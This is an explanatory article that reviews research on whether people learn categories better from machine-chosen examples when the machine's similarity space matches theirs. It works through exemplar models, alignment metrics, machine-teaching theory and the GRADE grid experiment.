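# Do people learn better from a machine's examples when it represents things as they do?

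## What does it mean for a machine and a learner to represent things alike?

Category learning is learning to sort things into kinds, such as edible and poisonous mushrooms. People often do this from labelled examples. A teacher shows a few items and names the category of each, and the learner must then categorise items the teacher never showed. The choice of examples matters because a few must represent a whole category. In machine teaching, a computer chooses them. It starts from a target (the categories the learner should end up with) and an assumption about how the learner generalises, then searches for the labelled examples, called the teaching set, that should bring the learner to the target.

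To do this, the program needs a way to determine which items are typical of a category and which lie near its edge. It can use a neural network, which encodes each image as a long list of numbers and treats two images as alike when their lists are close. People also find some things more alike than others, but their judgements may not match the network's. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) describes one standard image network in which lizards lay close to some plants and fruits because the pictures shared texture, colour or background. Most people would group lizards with other animals.

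Representational alignment is the extent to which two systems' internal representations agree, as defined in the survey *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023). The question here is whether people learn better from a machine's examples when its representations agree more closely with theirs. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) examines a different question, whether machines learn better when their representations resemble people's.

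### Similarity spaces

A representation can be pictured as a set of points. In *Representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) describe a brain region as a space with one dimension for each neuron, in which the pattern of activity that an object evokes is a point. A neural network can be described the same way, with artificial units in place of neurons. The arrangement of the points, called a similarity space, matters because it determines which items are close together and which are far apart.

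Psychologists usually infer a person's similarity space from behaviour. The classic method is multidimensional scaling, which Roger Shepard developed in the 1960s. Participants rate how similar the items in each pair are, or the experimenter counts how often they mistake one item for another. An algorithm then gradually moves points representing the items until similar ones lie close together and dissimilar ones far apart. The result is called a psychological embedding. Making one takes a lot of data because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items, so 120 images give 7,140 pairs.

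Shepard also proposed a law about these spaces. If one item has a property, people's readiness to assume that another item has it too should fall exponentially with the distance between the two. For decades the evidence came from small sets of simple stimuli such as colours and geometric shapes. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023) tested the law on photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, using 605,019 judgements. Some participants rated similarity directly. Others read that the animal in one picture had a made-up enzyme and rated how likely the animal in the other picture was to have it. An exponential curve fitted the data very well, with an average correlation of 0.96 after correction for noise.

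Across pairs of images, the two kinds of judgement correlated at 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and only 0.36 for vegetables. Noise in the ratings probably explains some of the disagreement, but for some materials, similarity ratings may also be a rather imprecise measure of how people generalise.

In *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, Chater and Vitányi suspect that distance in a space of a few dimensions is a suitable measure of similarity only for fairly simple stimuli, perhaps those with no noticeable part-whole structure.

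### How people generalise from examples

A similarity space does not yet say what a learner will do with a labelled example. For that one needs a rule, and the exemplar model is among the best-tested. According to this model people store the individual examples they have seen, and they classify a new item by its similarity to those stored examples. Nosofsky (1989), in *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, sets it out in three steps. In a simple version they are:

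distance(i, j) = w₁|xᵢ₁ − xⱼ₁| + w₂|xᵢ₂ − xⱼ₂| + …

similarity(i, j) = exp(−c × distance(i, j))

P(category A for item i) = (summed similarity of i to the examples of A) ÷ (summed similarity of i to all examples)

Here xᵢ₁ is the position of item i on the first dimension. The weights w add up to 1 and express how much attention the learner gives each dimension. The constant c sets how steeply similarity falls with distance. Nosofsky's full version allows other ways of combining the dimensions, such as straight-line distance, and adds a term for a learner's general bias towards one answer.

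An invented example with four items shows the arithmetic. The items are a green lizard, a sandy-yellow dog, a lime and a banana, and each has two features, kind (animal 0, fruit 1) and colour (green 0, yellow 1). The learner gives kind a weight of 0.75 and colour a weight of 0.25, and c is 4. The teacher has labelled the lizard "A" and the lime and the banana "B", and the learner must now label the dog.

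The dog differs from the lizard only in colour, so the distance is 0.25 and the similarity is exp(−1), or 0.368. It differs from the banana only in kind, which gives a distance of 0.75 and a similarity of 0.050. It differs from the lime in both, which gives a distance of 1 and a similarity of 0.018. The probability of "A" is 0.368 ÷ (0.368 + 0.050 + 0.018), or about 84 per cent. If colour instead counts for 0.75 and kind for 0.25, the dog lies nearest the banana and the probability of "A" drops to about 11 per cent, even though the items and labels are the same.

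In Nosofsky's experiment, students first learned to identify 16 semicircles that differed in size and in the angle of a line drawn inside them. Nosofsky built a two-dimensional space from their confusions and used it to predict how other students would sort the same figures into categories under four different schemes. The predictions were accurate, but they depended on attention weights that stretched the space along the dimension that mattered for the task and shrank it along the other. So a learner's similarity space depends partly on what the learner is trying to do, and a measurement taken in one task may not hold exactly in the next.

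Nosofsky, however, analysed only students who had learned reasonably well, 41 of 83 in the task about angles. Also, for these figures, which people easily confuse, a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve described similarity better than an exponential one. The best exponential version explained 91.2 per cent of the variance in the confusions, and the best Gaussian version with the same layout of points explained 96.0 per cent. The exponential form seems to suit items that people can easily tell apart, which are more common in teaching.

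### How researchers measure alignment

Suppose one set of weights belongs to a person, who weights kind at 0.75, and the other to a machine, which weights colour at 0.75. How well aligned are the two?

We cannot compare coordinates directly, because in real cases the dimensions do not correspond. A network may have thousands of units, none of which need match any particular feature in a person's mind. Kriegeskorte and Kievit instead recommend listing the distance between every pair of items in each space and comparing the two lists. The lists for the four items are as follows.

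| Pair | Distance for the person | Distance for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| lizard and dog | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| lizard and lime | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| lizard and banana | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| dog and lime | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| dog and banana | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| lime and banana | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Researchers usually summarize alignment as a correlation between the two columns. Both columns have an average of 0.667. The products of each pair's two deviations from that average add up to 0.083, and the squared deviations in each column add up to 0.583. Dividing 0.083 by 0.583 gives a Pearson correlation of 0.14, which is close to no alignment. Many researchers prefer to correlate the ranks of the distances (the Spearman correlation), since the relationship between the two scales may not be linear. On the same table, the Spearman correlation is 0.50.

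Linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is another common measure. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing neural networks. Let X be a table with one row per item and one column per feature of the first system, and let Y be the same for the second system. First subtract from each column its own average. Then

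CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where Xᵀ is X with rows and columns exchanged, and ‖·‖ means the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator is large when pairs of items that are similar in one space are also similar in the other, and the denominator removes the effect of overall scale. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives a geometric reading: CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables of similarities, and runs from 0 to 1. For the four items, with each feature multiplied by its weight, the numerator is 0.070 and the denominator 0.320, so CKA is 0.22.

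Rotating either space or enlarging it evenly doesn't change CKA. Stretching it along one dimension does, as Kornblith and colleagues intended. This matters for teaching because the person and the machine in the example use the same two features and differ only in how far each is stretched. That difference determines whether the dog is grouped with the lizard or with the banana, but a measure that ignored stretching would score the person and the machine as identical.

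Studies that report the same measure may compute it differently. In their survey, Muttenthaler and colleagues list several ways to estimate the quantity CKA is based on, and warn that the choice can change the score considerably. Two published CKA values may therefore not be comparable.

Researchers can also compare choices instead of distances. In an odd-one-out task, a participant sees three items and picks the one that least resembles the other two. One large dataset contains 1.46 million of these choices, made on images of 1,854 everyday objects from a set called THINGS. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, tested networks on the same triplets. They computed the similarity of each pair of images, took the most similar pair, and counted the remaining image as the network's choice. The score is the share of triplets on which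 the network's choice matches the human one. Guessing would score 33 per cent. The highest possible score is about 67 per cent, because people disagree with one another on many triplets, so a score of 50 per cent is roughly halfway between chance and the maximum. The lizard, dog, lime and banana form four possible triplets, and the person and the machine disagree on all of them.

In an odd-one-out task, whether people judge two items to be alike depends on the third. In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, participants judged chrome similar to moonstone when the third material was paper, but dissimilar when it was tin. The instructions matter too. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* used separate versions of the task for comparing objects by what they look like, what they are for, and where one would find them together. An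 alignment score therefore depends on which kind of similarity is measured, and teaching bird species might require a different kind from teaching kitchen safety.

The example has now produced four results for the same pair of spaces: 0.14, 0.50, 0.22 and no agreement at all. Some scatter is expected with only four items, but measures also disagree in much larger comparisons. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, compared 69 measures of how closely image networks resemble human or animal vision. Across 80 networks, the average correlation between measures was only 0.198. That average includes both brain recordings and behavioural tests, which one would not expect to agree closely, and behavioural measures built on the same dataset did agree well. But odd-one-out scores correlated better with measures of an early visual area of the brain than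 with other behavioural tests, which is hard to explain if all the measures capture the same quantity. The sensible response is to report several measures, as *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) does for language models.

The choice of items can also mislead. If the four items had been two green lizards and two bananas, the person's distances and the machine's would have been identical, because items of the same kind would also have shared a colour. The survey gives a realistic example. In natural photographs, shape and texture usually go together, which can hide the fact that people and networks rely on different cues.

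### Alignment, accuracy, task fit and the learner model

Alignment with the learner is easy to confuse with three other things that also affect how well a machine teaches.

Alignment is different from the accuracy of the teacher's labels. A machine can name every item correctly and still judge similarity differently from the learner. In an odd-one-out study, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that a network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image labelling, had almost no correlation with its agreement with people (0.099). Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to alignment, and an experiment has to vary the two separately to tell their effects apart. *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) does this with items arranged on a grid.

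Task fit is the degree to which a similarity space groups items as the categories do. It relates one space to one task, whereas alignment relates two spaces to each other. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, found a way to put a number on it. Their participants learned to deliver pictured objects to one of two cartoon dinosaurs, and a hidden feature, such as how metallic the object was, decided which dinosaur wanted it. Since the experimenters knew the features from which they had built the task, they could compute the CKA between those features and a network's own. (How well different networks then predicted people's choices is a separate matter.)

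The same calculation works for the invented case. If the task is to separate animals from fruits, the person's space has a task fit of 0.99 and the machine's has 0.11. If the task is to separate green things from yellow ones, the two figures swap. The alignment between person and machine is the same for both tasks. This makes results on real categories hard to interpret. When people learn well from a human-like network, the reason may be that the network resembles them, or that human-like spaces happen to suit the categories people have invented.

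The last is the learner model, the teacher's assumption about how the learner gets from examples to answers. A common choice is the nearest-neighbour learner, who gives each new item the label of the single most similar example. This is the exemplar model with c so large that only the closest example counts. A nearest-neighbour learner with the person's weights would answer "A" for the dog every time, while the exemplar learner answers "A" 84 per cent of the time. A teacher could therefore know the learner's similarity space exactly and still predict the wrong answers. Sucholutsky and colleagues used nearest-neighbour learners in their simulations, and they acknowledge that real people do much more than that.

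## How can a mismatch spoil correctly labelled examples?

A machine teacher chooses examples by predicting what the learner will conclude from them. If it predicts using a similarity space that doesn't match the learner's, it can choose correctly labelled examples that look ideal in its own space but mislead the learner.

### Teaching as an optimisation problem

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) introduces the subject with a learner who must find the threshold between 0 and 1 that separates two categories of numbers. A learner who receives random labelled numbers needs on the order of 1,000 of them to place the threshold to within 0.001. A learner who can ask for the label of any number needs about 10, because each answer halves the remaining range. A teacher who already knows the threshold needs to show only two numbers, one just below and one just above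 it.

In general the teacher solves

minimise: risk(h) + b × cost(D), where h = learner(D)

D is the teaching set and h is the rule the learner infers from it. The risk measures how far h is from the target, the cost is usually the number of examples, and b sets the weight given to brevity. For each candidate set, the teacher must work out which rule the learner would infer and then judge that rule. In two common variants, the teacher looks for either the smallest set that keeps the risk below a limit or the best set of a fixed size.

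When the learners are people, the function learner(D) has to be a psychological model. Zhu and colleagues imagine a geologist who wants to teach students to sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic, and suggest using Nosofsky's exemplar model to represent how the students learn.

Which examples teach best depends heavily on how the learner fits the data. Suppose the teacher wants to convey the line y = 2x and shows one point on it, (1, 2). A learner who fits a line through the origin finds the correct slope, 2. A learner who also penalises steep slopes (ridge regression, here with a penalty of 1) finds a slope of 1. To teach this second learner the correct slope with a single example at x = 1, the teacher would have to give the false value y = 4.

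### The teaching set in the learner's space

Sucholutsky and colleagues describe a mismatch of representations in the same framework. The teacher's items lie in a space X and the learner's in a space Y, and a transformation T carries each item from one to the other. The teacher chooses

(x₁, label₁), (x₂, label₂), …

and the learner receives

(T(x₁), label₁), (T(x₂), label₂), …

The examples keep their labels but may change position. The learner uses the second list to label the rest of Y and is scored on how well those labels match the true ones. In the simulations, the teacher finds the average position of each category in X and shows one item from near it. This is sensible if T keeps central items central.

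A small invented example shows the effect of a mismatch. Items 1 to 8 lie in order on a line in the learner's space. Items 1 to 4 belong to category A and items 5 to 8 to category B. A nearest-neighbour learner sees one labelled item from each category and must label the other six. A tie counts as half a correct answer.

This learner in effect draws a boundary halfway between the two examples. Items 2 and 7 put it at 4.5, exactly where it belongs, and the learner gets all six right. Items 1 and 5 put it at 3. Item 4 then falls on the wrong side and item 3 is a tie, so the score is 4.5. There are 16 possible pairs:

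| Examples shown | Correct out of 6 |
|---|---|
| 1 and 8, 2 and 7, 3 and 6, 4 and 5 | 6 |
| 1 and 7, 2 and 6, 3 and 5, 2 and 8, 3 and 7, 4 and 6 | 5.5 |
| 1 and 6, 2 and 5, 3 and 8, 4 and 7 | 5 |
| 1 and 5, 4 and 8 | 4.5 |

The average is 5.375, which is what a teacher would get by choosing at random.

Now suppose the items run 2, 1, 3, 4, 7, 6, 5, 8 in the teacher's space. Items 1 and 5 now stand second and seventh, the positions that items 2 and 7 hold for the learner. The teacher therefore predicts a perfect score for items 1 and 5, although no pair gives a lower score. It also predicts a perfect score for three other pairs (2 and 8, 3 and 6, 4 and 7). The learner would average 5.25 across these four pairs. So careful choice in the wrong space does slightly worse than random choice on average, and much worse if the teacher picks items 1 and 5.

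The teacher in this example has the correct label for every item. Its task fit is as good as the learner's, since both spaces put the four A items on one side and the four B items on the other. Only the alignment is imperfect, and it is still fairly high, with the distances between all 28 pairs of items correlating at 0.69 across the two spaces. A score like this doesn't rule out a bad choice of examples, because it averages over every pair, while a teaching set may depend on the positions of two items.

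A teacher who can show more examples can easily repair the damage. Adding item 4 to items 1 and 5 moves the boundary back to 4.5, so the learner labels every item correctly. Mismatch should therefore matter most when there are few examples.

### Harmless and harmful differences

Some differences between spaces make no difference to a nearest-neighbour learner. If the teacher's line ran from 8 to 1, or if its items lay twice as far apart, the same items would be central and the same example would be nearest to each new item. In a space with more dimensions the same holds for rotation, provided that distance means straight-line distance. (The version of the exemplar model given earlier adds up differences feature by feature, and rotation does change those sums.)

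Even enlargement can do slight harm with some learners. In the exemplar model, doubling all distances has the same effect as doubling the steepness constant c. With items 2 and 7 as examples and c at 1, the learner calls item 4 an "A" with a probability of 73 per cent. Doubling the distances raises that probability to 88 per cent. The favoured answer stays the same, but a teacher with the wrong scale would misjudge how reliably the learner gives it.

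Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching*, analyse learners who adjust their rule slightly after each example. The teacher knows the learning procedure but uses different features and cannot see the learner's current rule, so it estimates that rule by asking the learner to label or score some items. If one feature space is a rotation of the other, the teacher needs to do this only once, at the start. It can then simulate every later step in its own space, and any error in its initial estimate won't grow. If the mapping between the spaces stretches some directions more than others, the teacher in their method has to keep questioning the learner.

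Another experiment used images of handwritten 7s and 9s and gave the teacher and a simulated learner different random sets of 24 features. By questioning the learner, the teacher at first did about as well as a teacher that shared the learner's features and could observe it fully. It later fell behind because its estimate of the learner was only approximate.

Uneven stretching can do far more harm than the eight-item example suggests. In another example with the lizard, dog, lime and banana, the aim is to teach animals versus fruits. This time the teacher has the person's weights, which favour kind, and the learner has the machine's, which favour colour. The teacher considers two teaching sets, the lizard with the banana and the lizard with the lime. Both are perfect in the teacher's own space.

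After seeing the lizard and the banana, the learner goes by colour and gets both the dog and the lime wrong. The lizard and the lime share a colour, so after seeing those two the learner goes by kind instead and gets the dog and the banana right. A teacher who knew the learner's weights would always choose the second pair, but this teacher has no reason to prefer it.

If the learner cannot detect kind at all, the dog and the banana are represented as the same point, and no choice of examples can teach the learner to tell them apart.

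### Do people make use of matching structure?

In *System alignment supports cross-domain learning and zero-shot generalisation*, Aho, Roads and Love (2022) tested whether people learn to pair two sets of items faster when the relations among the items in one set mirror those in the other. Participants learned which of six houses on a map belonged to each of six cartoon monsters. The monsters varied in body colour, from blue to green, and in the angle of the pattern in their single eye. In the aligned condition, these two features corresponded to the two directions on the map, so monsters that looked alike lived near each other. In the misaligned condition, the experimenters assigned the monsters to houses at random. Participants in both conditions saw every monster in its correct home and got feedback on their answers, so they could succeed by rote.

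Among the 443 people analysed, the misaligned group needed five rounds of questions to reach the standard that the aligned group reached in two. When offered two new houses for a monster they had never seen, 131 of 222 people in the aligned group (59 per cent) chose the one that fitted the pattern, against 50 per cent expected by chance. Rotating the map for some participants made no significant difference, which fits the idea that rotation is harmless.

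The effect on accuracy was small (a partial eta squared of 0.016, meaning that alignment explained about 1.6 per cent of the variation not explained by other factors). Aho and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy to show a larger effect, since six pairs are not hard to memorise. They also fitted several computer models to each person's answers. A model based on matching the two structures as wholes fitted best for 84.2 per cent of the aligned group and 54.3 per cent of the misaligned group. If that model reflects how people learn, many people look for a matching structure even when there is none, and make mistakes as a result.

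This evidence about machine teaching is indirect, because no teacher selected the examples and the two systems were monsters and houses rather than a teacher's representation and a learner's. But it supports the theory's assumption that people use the relations among items when they learn, even when they could memorise the answers.

### Missing features and teaching risk

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure how much can go wrong when the learner lacks some of the teacher's features. Their learner watches demonstrations of behaviour instead of seeing labelled items. Each situation has a list of features, and its true value is a weighted sum of them. The teacher knows all the features, while the learner sees them through a matrix A, which may drop some or change their weights. The learner tries to behave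 so that the features, as it sees them, have the same totals as in the demonstration.

Let w be the list of true weights, scaled to length 1. The teaching risk is

ρ = the largest value of w · v, over all v of length at most 1 with Av = 0

The learner cannot detect a change v if Av = 0. The teaching risk is 0 if none of these undetectable changes matters, and 1 if the learner detects nothing that matters. Suppose the true weights are 0.8 for kind and 0.6 for colour. The risk is then 0.8 for a learner blind to kind and 0.6 for one blind to colour.

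Their main theorem bounds the gap between the true performance of the teacher and that of the learner:

gap < e ÷ s + ρ × d

Here e is an upper bound on the difference between the learner's feature totals and the demonstrated ones, as the learner sees them. s is the smallest factor by which A scales any direction perpendicular to the undetectable ones, and d is the largest possible distance between the true feature totals of two ways of behaving. The theorem assumes that value is linear in the features and that the learner's view is a linear transformation of the teacher's.

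A feature that the learner weights lightly but still detects adds nothing to the teaching risk, but it does affect s. If A multiplies kind by 0.25 and colour by 0.75, then s is 0.25, and a small error in the learner's imitation may be four times as large when measured in the true features. Better imitation can therefore make up for an underweighted feature, but not for a missing one.

One of their examples has a row of five cells with values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. The best behaviour is to go right and then alternate between the last two cells, but to this learner, that demonstration looks the same as going left and alternating between the two worst cells. In the worst case, the learner does better if the teacher demonstrates the mediocre behaviour of going to the middle and then alternating between it and the cell to its right.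 A learner that mistakes right for left then alternates between the middle cell and the cell to its left. As with the lizard and the lime, the best teaching material depends on what the learner can't tell apart.

In simulations on larger grids, learners' performance varied less as the teaching risk fell. Many learners did well even at fairly high risk, so the bound is pessimistic. Haug and colleagues also let the teacher reveal missing features one at a time, always choosing the one that reduced the risk most. This worked consistently better than revealing features at random. For a human learner, revealing a feature could mean pointing out something the person had not thought to look at.

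### When the teacher is slightly wrong

*Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) studies a case closer to that of labelled images. The learner considers a fixed set of candidate rules, each with a starting score. Whenever an example contradicts a rule, the learner multiplies that rule's score by 1 − r, where r is the learning rate. The learner then picks a rule with probability proportional to its score. The teacher looks for the smallest teaching set that should bring the learner's expected error below a target e.

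The teacher's mistakes about starting scores do limited damage. If every estimate is within 20 per cent of the true score, the learner's error is at most 1.5 times the target (1.2 ÷ 0.8). A mistake about the learning rate is much more dangerous. For a mistake of any size, there are tasks on which the learner's error is at least one half, which is no better than guessing between two categories.

A mistake about the learning rate, r, compounds with each example. Suppose the teacher's estimate of r is 0.9 when the true value is 0.5. After three contradictions, the teacher calculates that a wrong rule retains 0.1 per cent of its score and stops giving examples, but the rule actually retains 12.5 per cent. A mistake about the starting score, by contrast, stays the same proportion however many examples follow.

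For a teacher with the wrong feature space, the bound is

error ≤ (e × Qmax + d) ÷ (Q* × (1 − r)^(λ × m))

Qmax is the highest starting score of any rule, and Q* is the target rule's starting score. The distance m is the furthest apart that any item's positions in the teacher's and learner's spaces are, and d is the most by which the teacher misjudges any rule's error. The constant λ describes how smooth the task is. If a set of examples moves by up to m, no rule may change its answers on more than λ × m of them. The theorem also requires r to be below 1 and at least one rule to make no errors in the teacher's space.

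The bound can be very loose. Devidze and colleagues ran a simulation with 67 rules, equal starting scores, a learning rate of 0.5 and a target error of 0.001. With those settings, misjudging a rule's error by one percentage point raises the bound to 0.67, even if no example changes its label. That is higher than the 0.5 error rate expected from guessing.

In the simulation, however, teaching remained effective despite a mismatch. The task was to tell moths from butterflies in 160 images, each represented by a point in two dimensions. The researchers moved every point a fixed distance in a random direction and had the teacher choose examples using the shifted positions. They concluded that real data are often regular enough for the theory's assumptions to hold.

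That seems right for small random errors. But networks and people may differ systematically. A network that gives too much weight to background may shift all the moths photographed on bark in the same direction, perhaps a long way. These shifts would not cancel out over a category, as random ones tend to. The result is therefore weak evidence that a teacher can safely use an ordinary network's features.

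### When the teacher does not know the learner's space

A cautious teacher might try to choose examples that work for every space the learner could have. In *Teaching a black-box learner*, Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019) prove that this can require labelling every item. In a small case of their construction, three items with the features (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 1) form one category, and three with the same numbers made negative form the other. The learner attends to only one feature and looks for a threshold on it.

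If the teacher knows which feature the learner uses, two examples are enough: the items with 1 and −1 on that feature. These items are different for each feature. Suppose the teacher leaves out (1, 2, 3) and the learner uses the first feature. The other positive items both have a 2 there, so the learner may put the threshold at 1.5 and misclassify the missing item. The same argument applies to every item, so only the full set of six is safe. With k features, a teacher who doesn't know which one the learner uses needs 2k examples instead of two.

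This is a worst case, built so that each feature has its own borderline items. As a remedy, Dasgupta and colleagues propose quizzing the learner between examples. They prove that a teacher can then find a set of examples whose expected size exceeds the optimum only by a factor that grows slowly (logarithmically) with the number of items and of candidate rules. However, the method needs a very large number of quiz questions, and they note that it suits machine learners better than people.

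Their learner never contradicts an example it has seen, which is also an optimistic assumption about people. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) allows for learners who make mistakes when reasoning from the examples. The teacher looks for a set of examples that will, with high probability, lead the learner to an approximately correct rule.

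In *Interactive Optimal Teaching with Unknown Learners* (2018), Melo, Guerra and Lopes used human learners to test the value of asking questions. The learners had to learn an average, and the teacher was wrong about their starting guess. Suppose the true average rent in a city is $1,000. The teacher assumes that the learner starts with a guess of $800 and gives it the same weight as one example, so it shows a rent of $1,200 to bring the learner's estimate to $1,000. If the learner really started from $1,200, the estimate does not move. An ordinary rent of $1,000 would have brought it down to $1,100, so here too the optimised example is worse than a naive one.

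In one experiment, 62 engineering students estimated average rents in unnamed American cities. One program used each student's latest guess to choose the next example. A second used only the first three guesses, to estimate where the student had started. A third showed random rents. Students taught by the first program had significantly smaller errors than both other groups, after 8 examples and after 30. The second program had no clear advantage over random examples.

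A guess about rent is a single number, so it is easy to correct for. Finding out what a learner knows in an unfamiliar feature space takes many more questions. In the setting that Liu and colleagues analyse, the teacher needs about as many questions as there are features if the learner gives graded answers. If the learner only names a category, the number of questions grows roughly with the square of the number of features.

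## Does alignment predict learning when the teacher's accuracy is controlled?

Most of the evidence so far that a mismatch harms teaching comes from theory and simulated learners. In their 2024 grid study, Sucholutsky and colleagues also tested the idea on 480 people. They call the set-up GRADE in their 2025 revision.

### The grid

The items in GRADE are the cells of a square grid, and an item's representation is its position. Each cell belongs to a hidden category. In one layout the categories are the grid's four quadrants, and in the other they are its columns. The teacher labels one cell from each category, and the student has to label all the others.

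The researchers create misalignment by swapping cells in the teacher's copy of the grid, so a cell in the student's top left corner may lie near the bottom right for the teacher. Alignment is again the correlation between distances, here over the 630 pairs of cells in a six-by-six grid.

The teacher chooses cells based on the centre of each category in its own grid. The researchers vary its accuracy separately by giving it the wrong label for each cell with a set probability. The teacher passes some of these wrong labels on to the student. They may also change which cells it chooses, because it works out the centres from the labels it has.

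Human teachers sometimes choose central examples too. In *What Makes a Good Example?*, Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026) asked 24 adults to pick examples for teaching trainees to recognise invented alien species. Each species varied smoothly between two extreme creatures. When participants could show only one example, they chose the midpoint most often (26.4 per cent, against 12.5 per cent for each extreme), but overall their choices were not reliably closer to the middle than random ones would be. When they could show two or three, they spread them much more widely than chance. GRADE's rule is therefore a reasonable way to choose one example per category, but a poor guide to how people would plan a longer lesson.

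Qiu and colleagues also used two image networks to identify the most typical alien. One network placed it at the midpoint of the range, and the other placed it, on average, 38 per cent of the way along. So two networks can differ on which item is central even when the items vary along a single smooth dimension.

### Simulated students

At any given error rate that was not too high, the simulated nearest-neighbour students did better with a more aligned teacher. Some did better with a well-aligned teacher that made mistakes than with a more accurate but badly aligned one. Sucholutsky and colleagues found similar curves for other grid sizes and numbers of categories.

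A misplaced example can lower a student's score. Suppose the teacher labels the centre of each quadrant in a six-by-six grid. A nearest-neighbour student then gets all 32 remaining cells right. If the top left example moves down by one cell, four cells become equally close to two examples, and the student's expected score drops to 94 per cent.

When the categories are columns, six examples in row 3 also produce a perfect score. But if the example in column 2 moves down to row 4, the student mislabels seven cells, three more become ties, and the expected score drops to 71 per cent. Columns are long and thin, so once the examples are out of line, many cells lie closer to an example from another column than to the one from their own. The shape of the categories therefore affects how much misalignment lowers the score, at least for students who follow this rule.

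### The experiment with people

The participants were Americans recruited through the website Prolific. Half saw a six-by-six grid of blank cells that differed only in position. The other half saw a seven-by-seven grid of stick-figure dinosaurs that differed in nine features, such as body length and neck angle. Sucholutsky and colleagues arranged the dinosaurs by two principal components, which are combinations of features that capture as much of the variation as possible, so neighbouring dinosaurs tended to look alike.

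For each kind of grid and each layout, the researchers generated six teachers with different levels of alignment. This made 24 conditions of 20 people each. Every teacher's labels were all correct. The researchers told participants how many categories there were and that the teacher would reveal one label for each, but not what shape the categories had. Participants then used a menu to choose a category for each remaining cell.

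The table shows how strongly the teacher's alignment correlated with the average accuracy of the people it taught. The p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least this strong if the two were unrelated.

| Grid | Quadrants | Columns | Both layouts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank cells | 0.91 (p = 0.013) | 0.59 (p = 0.221) | 0.59 (p = 0.054) |
| Dinosaurs | 0.52 (p = 0.286) | 0.86 (p = 0.027) | 0.63 (p = 0.037) |

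The clearest result is for quadrants on the blank grid and for columns on the dinosaur grid, but this difference may be due to chance, because each correlation for a single layout is based on only six teachers. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.50 to 0.94 for the correlation of 0.52, and from 0.38 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.91. The two correlations could easily reflect the same underlying relationship.

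All four correlations are positive, though only two are significant on their own. Pooling them with Fisher's transformation gives an average of about 0.77, with an interval from 0.42 to 0.92. This is fairly good evidence that people in this task learned more from better aligned teachers.

The effect was moderate. An increase of 0.1 in alignment went with a gain in accuracy of 2.1 percentage points on the blank grid and 1.4 points on the dinosaur grid. If the trend is linear over the whole range, going from no alignment to perfect alignment would add 21 points on the blank grid, or six to seven more correct cells out of about 30, and 14 points on the dinosaur grid, or about six more out of a little over 40.

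### Is it the alignment or the position of a few examples?

The 480 participants saw only 24 sets of examples, because each teacher produced a single set. Twenty people per teacher is enough for a decent estimate of how well that set taught, but not to tell whether another teacher with the same alignment would have done as well. The calculation with columns suggests that two such teachers could differ a lot. Testing several teachers at each level, with fewer people for each, would have made better use of the same number of participants.

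The swaps lowered the teacher's task fit as well as its alignment, because a quadrant that forms a block in the student's grid is scattered across a shuffled teacher's grid. The experiment controls the teacher's accuracy but not its task fit, so the correlations alone don't show whether alignment or task fit matters.

Suppose instead that the researchers had swapped cells only within quadrants. The teacher's space would still group the items exactly as the categories do, and even after thorough shuffling, its alignment with the student would average about 0.47. But the cell the teacher picks from the middle of each quadrant could be any member of that quadrant for the student. A teacher with a completely shuffled grid has an average alignment of 0, and the cell it picks could also be any member of the category. On average, the two teachers would show equally good examples, despite their very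 different alignment scores.

The score therefore predicts learning only to the extent that it tracks where the chosen examples fall in the student's space. It probably does this quite well when the mismatch comes from random swaps over the whole grid, but it may not for other kinds of mismatch.

None of the 24 conditions used randomly chosen examples as a baseline. The least aligned teachers come close, since a thoroughly shuffled teacher in effect picks a random member of each category and labels it correctly. On this reading, the experiment shows that people learn better from carefully chosen examples than from roughly random ones. It can't show whether a mismatched teacher does worse than random, as the teacher of the eight items on a line did. Doing worse than random probably requires a systematic mismatch, which random swaps don't produce.

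Sucholutsky and colleagues also didn't measure the participants' own similarity spaces. They assumed that the grid was the participants' space and calculated each teacher's alignment with that. This assumption seems safe for blank cells but is less certain for the dinosaurs, because a person might pay attention mainly to the neck, say, and see the figures as much more or less alike than their positions imply. However, the dinosaurs were laid out in order on the screen, so a participant could also ignore their looks and go by position. This makes the dinosaur task easier to interpret, but also less like learning from real pictures, which don't come arranged by similarity.

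### How people labelled the grid

The teacher chose its examples on the assumption that students would copy the label of the nearest example. Many people didn't, especially when the categories were columns. Several tiled the grid in various ways. Sucholutsky and colleagues suggest that people strongly expect categories not to be columns. This may be why the teachers' ordering was less clear in the column conditions.

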